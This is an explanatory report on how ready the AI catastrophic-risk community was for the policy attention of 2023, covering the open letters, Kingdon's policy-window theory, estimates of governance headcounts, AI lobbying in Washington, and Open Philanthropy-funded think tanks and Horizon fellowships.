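# How ready was the AI catastrophic-risk community for the policy attention of 2023?

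## What happened in 2023, and what would being ready have meant?

The AI catastrophic-risk community is the loose set of people and organisations who work on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to prevent disasters on the scale of mass death or human extinction. It grew over about two decades out of a few research institutes, an internet subculture and a handful of donors. For most of that time governments took little notice of it, but that changed suddenly in 2023. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the US president had signed an executive order on AI and the British prime minister had hosted a summit on its most extreme dangers. People inside the community, the philanthropists who fund it and its critics have disagreed since about how ready it was, and some critics think it was better prepared than it should have been.

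### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Much of the press attention that followed went to long-term risks and the fear of human extinction, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first of the year's two famous warnings. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. It also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditing and certification, liability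 for harm, and public money for safety research. It published a paper of policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks after the letter. The letter had more than 1,000 signatories in March, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the institute's own count has since passed 31,000, but no laboratory paused.

On May 1, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so he could warn freely about the technology. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in the US Senate and asked Congress to license the most capable models. Critics saw this as a market leader asking for a barrier against its competitors, which the online timeline *The Year of Governance* calls "a moat built of compliance".

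The second warning, published on 30 May, was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three frontier AI companies (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the Center, a non-profit, explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. The short text was also easy to sign because it asked nobody to do anything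 in particular, whereas the pause letter had asked companies to make a sacrifice.

Governments acted in the autumn. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. On 1 and 2 November, Rishi Sunak, whose government had by then turned its AI policy towards safety, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

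### Who the community was, and who paid for it

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the community to two research groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of a machine with general human-level abilities. In 2005, after the staff realised that such a machine might do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, the institute began to work on the danger instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival. The rationalists, an online subculture that meets on the forum LessWrong, grew around these two groups, as did, later, effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how donations and careers can do the most good.

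Most of these people saw the danger mainly as the technical problem of making a very capable machine keep to human values. AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, came second. Campos and Schiff place the large shift towards policy after the warnings of 2023, and that timing is evidence about how ready the community was.

The community also had old ties to the companies it worried about. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic. The community and the companies overlapped, but they were not the same thing.

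Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and separated from it in 2017. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommends grants and the couple decide, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, is careful to point out. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) adds that the two had recently become more involved. Open Philanthropy started supporting work on AI safety in 2015, when, as Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, few other philanthropists were interested. By 2023 its grants to the field came to $330 million, on Campos and Schiff's figures. That total covers technical research, fellowships, conferences and training as well as policy, so it is a poor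 guide to how many people were working on laws. Another large funder, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed with the exchange in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

Researchers who study bias, privacy, surveillance and AI's effects on workers mostly belong to a different field, usually called AI ethics. Officials were already familiar with that field before 2023. Campos and Schiff observe that government AI strategy documents very commonly contain long sections on ethics. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the two groups disagree most sharply over how likely AI is to escape human control. People on the catastrophic-risk side generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future. As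 a result, they also disagree about urgency, money and the right kind of regulation.

According to the same essay, the two camps are caricatures, and their concerns do overlap. Both distrust the companies' commitment to responsible development and worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability. But there was also resentment. Many in AI ethics saw the catastrophic-risk side as better organised and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some on the catastrophic-risk side disputed that they had more resources.

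### Kingdon's policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the idea of a policy window in 1984, after studying how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that a window opens only when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution already exists, and politicians have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called these "streams" because each runs at its own speed and for its own reasons, and the window is the short time when they meet.

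Most policy windows close before anybody uses them, mainly because attention can jump to a new subject in a week, while a serious proposal takes far longer to develop. Researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups have to pass it around and revise it until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on it. Anyone who starts drafting when attention arrives will probably finish after it has gone. This is why Kingdon describes advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the people who join a solution to a problem at the right moment policy entrepreneurs.

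Later scholars have qualified this, and several of the qualifications, which Signé (2026) reviews in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, matter for AI. Thomas Birkland found that a dramatic event does not open a window by itself; much depends on how clear the harm is and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. In 2023 the harm was unclear. The window opened before most of the truly dangerous capabilities existed (Leicht, 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*), so advocates were asking for rules about systems nobody had yet built.

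Other researchers separate getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a decision. Getting onto the agenda may produce only a commitment to do something, and the bargaining that turns a commitment into law needs different people with different skills. Åsa Knaggård, another political scientist in Signé's review, distinguishes policy entrepreneurs from "problem brokers", who persuade officials that a problem exists without offering a remedy. The extinction statement was almost entirely problem brokering. The pause letter went further, but most of its requests to governments lacked detail. "Oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems" becomes a policy only when somebody has decided which systems it covers, which agency is responsible, what powers that agency has and who pays.

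No advocacy group can schedule a technological shock or an election. What it can have in place beforehand comes down to four things:

1. People. Proposals improve only if somebody spends years writing, circulating and revising them, and Birkland's finding about organised groups points the same way. The people who count here are those who work on policy. A large staff of machine-learning researchers would not do.
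2. Access to officials. Signé notes that Cairney and Zahariadis judge policy entrepreneurs by their persistence, their access to centres of power and their skill at building coalitions. Established policy circles tend to resist less experienced advocates, so an acquaintance made before the window opens is worth more than one made during it.
3. Usable proposals. Kingdon's own tests apply: whether the measure would work, what it would cost, and whether specialists, the public and elected politicians could accept it.
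4. Independent technical expertise. Kingdon does not list this separately, but it follows from a premise of his theory, that officials lack the time and knowledge to settle a question themselves and so must choose whom to trust. On AI, the companies know most. Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé summarises, call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs", because they can promote a problem, supply the solution and lobby for it all at once. Officials who want to check what a company tells them need experts who do not work for it.

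These conditions help, but a group could meet all of them and still fail. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether Kingdon's model is too flexible a metaphor to test properly. Some in the community had seen a related difficulty. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even governments that fully understood the danger might not act in time, because many of the measures specialists favoured looked slow to put in place.

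### Three verdicts

One view is that the community was too small and had not prepared. A sympathiser put this bluntly in a 2023 LessWrong discussion titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, asking why, after some twenty years, nobody had trained spokespeople, cultivated political contacts or written plans for when the public began to care. A researcher at an AI company replied that they had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people came round, and would have wanted more "huge asks" ready had they foreseen such a sudden change. Others thought the question unfair. One wrote that the field had been tiny until the year before, and that a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years because nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for. Campos and Schiff also describe a surge in demand on a small number of experts. The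 complaint was still being made in 2026, when *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a personal essay that applies Kingdon to AI safety, credited several organisations with good policy work but found very little on how to communicate it when a crisis opens a policy window. Leicht is also disappointed, but puts less of the blame on the community's size. He thinks the window was too small for advocates' ambitions.

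Berger takes the opposite view. He wrote in March 2024 that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees had worked on AI risk for years and were "well-prepared to play important roles in the policy debate". He was assessing his own organisation's grants, so some caution is warranted, but people with less at stake agreed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion rejected its premise, arguing that, thanks to two decades of groundwork, extinction risk had within months become a respectable concern among leading researchers and the British government was paying for safety work. Another, from the Center for AI Safety, had expected a flood of interest and moved from technical research to outreach in 2022. This person held back a finished paper for months to publish it after GPT-4 came out. That is very close to Kingdon's advocate lying in wait, although this person had prepared an argument about the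 danger, not a draft law.

The third verdict is that the community had too much influence. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a form of this charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022). She wrote of the movement's "alarming levels of influence" and accused it of driving the AI research agenda into a race to build harmful systems. She was then criticizing its influence on research more than on legislation. By October 2023 the concern was about Washington, where Open Philanthropy was paying for policy fellows in government. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a *Fortune* newsletter, treated the arrangement as Silicon Valley quietly trying to sway officials from the inside, and as a reminder of how vulnerable government is to special interests. Lazzaro compared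 it with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The comparison gives some sense of scale, but it also blurs the distinction between a philanthropy and the companies that many of its grantees wanted to regulate.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a philosophical objection more basic than the complaint about fellows. It disputes one of the two main arguments for expecting AI to threaten human survival, that capable systems would tend to seek power, and holds that policy interest on the scale of Sunak's summit needs a correspondingly strong case. On that view, more staff, better contacts and readier drafts would not have been an improvement, because they would have given a weak argument more influence in government.

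## How many people worked on AI catastrophic-risk governance at the end of 2022?

When ChatGPT came out, roughly 100 people in the world worked full-time on AI governance to prevent a catastrophe. The true number could have been 50 or 200, because nobody took a census and the few people who made estimates disagreed about whom to count. Most of the organisations on their lists did research, so even fewer people had the job of talking to officials.

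The estimates come in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two half-time workers make one.

### Hilton's estimate

The best-documented figure comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimates that the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers worldwide were directly trying to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical safety research, and the other quarter, about 100 people, did strategy, governance research and advocacy.

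Until 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours had estimated a total of 300 people, about a third of them outside technical research, which also comes to about 100. The revision therefore added technical researchers and left the governance figure unchanged. Hilton attributed the change to a better estimate rather than growth in the field. Even the new estimate took only about two days, compared with three or four hours for the old one. Hilton doubted that more time would help much, since the underlying records were poor and someone would still have to judge whom to include.

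Hilton's estimate depends heavily on those judgement calls. Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on existential risk from AI, but excluded people still training for such work and people in AI ethics whose work might reduce the danger indirectly. Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but the 90% interval of 2 to 2,357 is too wide for the figure to be of much use.

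Hilton reached the figure of 400 using three methods. First, Hilton went through AI Watch, a public database of staff at organisations in the field, and judged how many people at each organisation worked directly on the problem. Second, Hilton adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science, and added an allowance for academics in other subjects. Third, Hilton took the list of organisations in McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and adjusted only its categories, to match the other two methods.

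| Starting point | Technical FTE (mean) | Governance FTE (mean) | 90% interval for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 | 51 to 359 |
| Leech's method | 580 | 100 | 48 to 268 |
| McAleese's list | 267 | 81 | 36 to 193 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | |

The geometric mean of the three governance figures is the cube root of their product (151 × 100 × 81 = 1,223,100), or about 107. The same calculation gives about 312 for technical research. The total is 419, which Hilton rounded to 400, and governance is about a quarter of it.

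A geometric mean suits guesses of this kind because they tend to be wrong by a multiple. If the truth is 100, a guess of 50 is off by the same factor as a guess of 200. The geometric mean of those two guesses is 100, while the ordinary average is 125, because 200 is further from 100 than 50 is. Hilton assumed that the uncertainty in each estimate was roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The number itself then cannot fall below zero and has a long tail of high values.

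The choice of average hardly affects the governance estimate, since the ordinary average of the three means is 111. It matters more for technical research, where the adapted version of Leech's method gave a mean of 580 and an interval reaching 1,848. An ordinary average would have raised the technical estimate from 312 to 348.

The width of the intervals is a much bigger problem. The governance estimates have a lowest bound of 36 and a highest of 359, a tenfold range. Under the lognormal assumption, combining the three estimates would give a 90% interval of about 65 to 180 if they were independent, because their errors would partly cancel, but about 45 to 265 if they all shared the same errors.

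The second case is probably closer to the truth. All three routes depend largely on the same visible organisations and on similar ideas about who belongs to the field. Someone who worked on general security policy at a Washington think tank and worried about AI catastrophe could easily be missing from all three.

### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese published the original count in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The corrected version gives 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. One of Hilton's three estimates is McAleese's list with minor changes, so the non-technical count was bound to be fairly close to Hilton's 107 and doesn't independently confirm it.

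One advantage of the list is that readers can dispute each entry. McAleese used staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and questions to employees to make a low, middle and high estimate for each organisation. The low estimates add up to 41 and the high ones to 203. McAleese warned that the non-technical half was less accurate, partly because the work is harder to define and partly because that half had received less effort.

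The named organisations are below, with the figures from McAleese's later count in 2025 beside them.

| Organisation | FTE, 2022 count | FTE, 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | 20 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 10 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | 8 | 5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | 5 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
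| Epoch AI | 4 | 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 3 |
| AI Impacts | 3 | 3 |
| **Total for these twelve** | **76** | **166** |

The 2022 count includes another ten people listed as "other". McAleese found about 45 researchers on Google Scholar who labelled their work "AI governance", and all but about eight were at organisations already on the list.

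No organisation on the 2022 list had more than ten people by McAleese's middle estimate. Ten is a small staff for a research institute, and a very small one for a group that might have to follow bills, answer consultations and brief officials in several countries in the same month.

A reader who signed as Mauricio thought even this was too high and argued for about 55. Mauricio pointed out that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, was not focused on AI safety, and that two other groups on the original list had no full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese accepted much of this, removing those two groups and cutting the Leverhulme Centre from ten people to four and Epoch AI from ten to four. Other readers thought some numbers were too low, and McAleese doubled the figures for OpenAI and DeepMind and added Open Philanthropy. These changes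 largely offset each other, and the total fell only from 93, when Mauricio objected, to 86.

"Non-technical" is also a loose label, which McAleese used for research about the field itself as well as for governance and policy research. Five of the 86 worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. Seven worked at Epoch AI and AI Impacts, which mainly study AI's progress and possible future. Twenty worked for OpenAI or DeepMind, though McAleese had low confidence in the counts for those two companies. Excluding all of these people leaves 54, which is a better guide than 86 to how many people could research policy for governments without working for a company that the policy would affect. Even some of the 54 were philosophers or forecasters.

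A larger number from the same autumn may seem to contradict all this. In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people whom it had reason to think knowledgeable about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning governance with an eye to humanity's long-run future. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, asked them among other things which of 53 possible goals they would like to see funded. It received 107 replies. (That this matches Hilton's 107 FTE is a coincidence.)

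The 229 people had relevant knowledge but did not necessarily work on the subject full-time. They could include someone who ran a technical laboratory or spent one day a week on policy. The two figures are consistent if there was about 100 full-time jobs' worth of work, with 200 or so informed people around it. The smaller number matters more for readiness, because an informed person with another job can answer a questionnaire but cannot leave that job for three months when a legislator asks for help with a bill.

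### Counting backwards from 2025

McAleese repeated the estimate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and got about 500 non-technical FTE. The count is 500 people at 49 organisations in the text and 489 at 45 in the table below it, a trivial difference. The apparent fivefold growth since 2022 needs more careful interpretation.

Some of the growth is real. By McAleese's figures, the twelve organisations in the table above grew from 76 people to 166. Organisations that opened in 2023 or later, or took up advocacy only then, account for another 195 people. Of those, 85 work at three public bodies that did not exist in 2022: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments hired these people after the policy window opened, so they cannot be evidence of what the community had ready beforehand.

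The rest of the increase is partly a change in whom McAleese counted. The 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, although both work mainly on the nearer-term harms that AI ethics deals with. It also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge. A researcher there replied that the centre covers many ethics and humanities subjects and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that some of the estimates might be too high and offered to lower the one for the centre.

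An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research centre, objected that McAleese had in effect counted the staff of AI safety organisations. That left out several Chinese groups and the many people who do such work in universities or elsewhere without using the label. The academic expected these omissions to outweigh the overcounting. The 2025 governance list also has entries for OpenAI and DeepMind but none for Anthropic or xAI. McAleese described each individual number as an "intuitive guess" made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

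The 2022 count is rough, but it is a better guide to how many people there were in 2022 than the 2025 data. McAleese's newer model gives each organisation its present size for every year since it was founded. When one reader remembered far fewer researchers in 2015 than the model showed, McAleese agreed that the number was too high and gave this as the reason. Twenty-five of the 45 governance organisations existed by the end of 2022, and they have 294 staff in the 2025 table, so the model would show all 294 as already working there at that time. The Centre for the Governance of AI would account for 40 of them, four times as many as McAleese had found there at the time.

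Nobody seems to have published a comparable governance headcount for 2026. In the middle of that year, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, still used McAleese's figure of 500. The essay compared the 45 organisations with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations admitted as observers to the UN climate convention. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has told a reader that the organisation commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished. Todd was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

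80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* likewise puts the number of people working on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand people" in total. Neither figure separates governance from technical work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly tallied a different group, the safety staff of AI companies, and suggested they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

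### Researchers and advocates

A headcount is little help in judging readiness unless we know what work the people did. Hilton put research and advocacy in one category, and McAleese's 2022 post was about researchers. The only count that separates research from advocacy came later and covers only the United States.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, made this count in 2025. Green-Lowe went through the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title into two groups. The first was researchers, fellows and policy analysts, and the second was communications directors, engagement specialists and people in government relations. Green-Lowe divided managers and support staff between the groups according to what their organisation did. The count excluded government employees, most professors,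 technical researchers and organisations that mainly recruit or raise money.

The result was 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The CeSIA essay repeats this ratio.

The count is part of Green-Lowe's argument that funders should move money from research to advocacy, and Green-Lowe's own advocacy group had recently failed to get money from most of them. Green-Lowe did not publish the list of people, though readers with a specific concern could ask to see it, so outsiders cannot easily check how Green-Lowe classified them. Still, the ratio of researchers to advocates stays above 3 under some obvious changes to the count. Green-Lowe left out the group's own ten staff, on the grounds that they would probably soon need other jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Green-Lowe also left out the 22 people at Epoch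 AI, and counting them as researchers would raise it to 4.

Relying on job titles is a weaker point, because many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. That would add the equivalent of ten advocates and still leave nearly three researchers for each advocate. Both fractions are guesses, and a well-known researcher whom a Senate office already trusts may achieve far more per hour than a full-time advocate.

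The ratio is only suggestive for 2022. If it had held worldwide, about 23 of Hilton's 107 people would have been advocates, but the real number was quite possibly lower. McAleese's 2025 list has nine organisations in its "advocacy" category, with 79 staff in total. Six of them, including PauseAI and ControlAI, began that work in 2023 or later, and they have 46 of the 79 staff. The other three are the Future of Life Institute, the Future Society and the Center for AI Safety, which opened only in 2022. Much of the advocacy that Green-Lowe thought too small in 2025 had therefore not started by the end of 2022.

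The balance in 2022 was not necessarily a mistake. Green-Lowe thinks concentrating on research was right a decade earlier, because a new field needs abstract research before it has anything to advocate. The disagreement is about when it stopped being right. The counts do show that a community with about 100 governance staff, most of them researchers, had very few people to send when officials started asking for meetings.

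### Lobbyists in Washington

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must file disclosure forms, so they are much easier to count than AI safety researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Public Citizen, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate power, counted 272 organisations lobbying on AI-related issues in 2022 and 566 in 2023. It defined these issues broadly, including self-driving cars and facial recognition.

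OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, searched the forms only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" (*AI Lobby Expands*), which gives lower totals. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported 158 organisations in 2022 and 451 in 2023. OpenSecrets' figure for 2023 was 460 by the time ABC News published *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. By either definition, the number of organisations at least doubled in a year.

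Public Citizen counted 1,552 lobbyists in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. Those totals count a lobbyist once for each client, and the 3,410 in 2023 were 2,136 different people. If double counting was about as common in 2022, a little under 1,000 people lobbied that year. In 2023, 85% of the lobbyists represented corporate interests.

The 1,000 lobbyists and 100 governance staff should not be compared as if they were opposing sides. The data include any lobbyist who raised AI with officials, even one who spent the rest of the year on tax or farm subsidies, so the lobbyist count does not measure full-time equivalents. Only a fifth of the 2023 total worked for technology clients. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and universities hired many of the others, and most of them probably had no view on human extinction.

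The comparison still shows what else was competing for officials' time and how fast other interests could grow. In the first quarter of 2023, 323 lobbyists reported contacting the White House about AI-related issues. By the fourth quarter, the number had risen to 931. A large company that wants more people in Washington can hire experienced lobbyists or tell its existing ones to work on AI too. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 81 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023, while McAleese had found 86 people in non-technical AI safety work worldwide.

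## Who had a way into government when interest surged?

About 100 people could not brief every official who wanted a briefing in 2023, but a few could have considerable influence if they already worked in the right place. In Washington, the community reached government mostly through think tanks with much broader interests and through temporary government posts that a philanthropist paid for. In London, the government directly appointed several sympathetic people after the surge of interest began.

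### Think tanks in Washington and London

These organisations had some standing with officials, or with the public, at the start of 2023.

| Organisation | Main work | Was AI catastrophe its main concern? | Its way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Washington | Research on technology and national security | No | Testimony to Congress; former staff in the White House |
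| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Washington | Defence and foreign policy research | No, though some of its researchers studied the danger | Established standing as a security think tank |
| RAND, near Los Angeles and in Washington | Research for government, much of it on defence | No, though its chief executive took the danger seriously | Two senior people who had just worked in the White House |
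| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Oxford | Research on AI governance | Largely | A head of policy who had advised the Cabinet Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), London | Advice to the British government on extreme risks | One of several, alongside biological risks | Founders who had been civil servants |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | Advocacy and open letters | Yes, alongside other threats such as nuclear war | Mainly public pressure |

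AI catastrophe was not the main concern of the Washington institutions with the best access. The organisations mainly concerned with it had smaller staffs, and several were British. So the community's influence on American officials depended heavily on a few individuals inside general-purpose institutions.

The fullest account of these people is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's spokesperson told Politico that the centre chose its own research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed harms that AI was already causing. CSET may have been most useful to the catastrophic-risk community through its staff's later careers. Jason Matheny, its founding director, went on to oversee technology and national security policy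 in the Biden White House and then to run RAND. Remco Zwetsloot, who recruited staff for CSET in its first year, later founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical specialists in government.

RAND already had staff with White House experience when Open Philanthropy gave it two grants in April and May 2023, $5.5 million for research on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, both to spend at Matheny's discretion. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, and by the time the grants came he was already circulating a plan to license the developers of advanced AI. In an email of 19 April he wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the draft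 was unfinished.

The think tank CNAS received several smaller grants from Open Philanthropy, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. This was Scharre's own view, as CNAS takes no institutional positions.

The British organisations were smaller but closer to the centre of government. Former civil servants set up CLTR in 2020, and most of its money came from a fund established by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the summer of 2023, CLTR and GovAI worked with researchers from several AI companies on a paper about regulating the most capable models. CLTR then presented it at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers and senior officials from the science department. CLTR was also arranging for its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to work in that department one day a week before the Bletchley summit.

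### How a grant becomes a government post

Zwetsloot's idea for a fellowship came from a hiring problem. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people at CSET who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to employ. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship for the technical people, and Zwetsloot ran it as a consultant until he could set up Horizon as a separate non-profit in 2022. The first round worked like this:

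1. Open Philanthropy put up the money. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15, or about $191,000 per fellow. That figure includes grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme.
2. Candidates applied by 15 September 2021 with a CV, essays and a statement of motivation. The programme chose its finalists in November and December.
3. The finalists learned how Washington works. Those bound for agencies or think tanks trained part-time for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, with one weekend in the capital. Those bound for Congress trained full-time for three weeks.
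4. Each finalist then had to persuade an office to take them. The programme coached them and introduced them to hiring managers. Candidates for Congress had three weeks to find a host, the others had two months, and anyone who failed left the programme.
5. The fellow went to work full-time for the host while somebody else paid. According to Open Philanthropy, some fellows received their pay from it directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to cover such salaries in Congress and federal agencies.
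6. The first term lasted 12 months, or six for junior fellows at think tanks, and could double if everyone agreed. Meanwhile the programme helped fellows look for a permanent policy job.

By the second round, which had 20 fellows, the part-time training had grown to roughly ten weeks. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

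An office has good reason to accept a fellow, since it gets a specialist it could not otherwise afford and keeps the right to choose. The model was also familiar, because the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress already ran similar fellowships. Open Philanthropy's programme page reported that TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 congressional offices had wanted one of the association's 30 fellows the year before.

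A fellowship is a slow way to get people into government. The first 15 fellows applied more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy's list shows that ten of them went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Only three of the AI fellows were in government, one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and one with a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

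Some of the AI fellows worked on issues other than catastrophic risk. One, who had studied algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in government technology. Another, at CSET, had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which campaigns on the harm data systems do to Black people.

Heinrich's fellow is probably the best example of the preparation Kingdon had in mind. The fellow was an astrophysicist who had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers while working for Nvidia, the chip company. In 2022 the fellow began supporting the senator's technology work and the Senate AI Caucus. A year later Heinrich was one of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, draw up AI legislation, which nobody choosing a host office in early 2022 could have known would happen.

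The programme has grown a great deal since. In a job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training for 2026. The 2026 cohort is as large as the first two combined.

### Where the fellows were in October 2023

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It identified six congressional offices and committees where Horizon fellows worked or had worked. Five of these fellows specialised in AI and one in biosecurity.

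| Office | Fellow's field | What the office said about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The fellow always worked under senior aides |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | Limited involvement in AI; mostly work for a commission on biotechnology |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
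| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Mostly work on the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee later hired the fellow |

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Schumer's three lieutenants on AI, so these were very good placements. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, though Politico didn't say how many were at each. Two fellows, one from Heinrich's office and one from Rounds's, appear in photographs of the closed Senate forum in September, where senators met technology executives and researchers.

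These facts show that fellows had access, but not that any of them changed a clause in a bill, a vote or a line of spending. Politico did not identify a case where one did. The offices' replies suggest the fellows had modest roles, but an office has an obvious reason to play down the influence of somebody whose salary comes from outside. Open Philanthropy's own programme page had told applicants that congressional fellows would help draft legislation and educate members.

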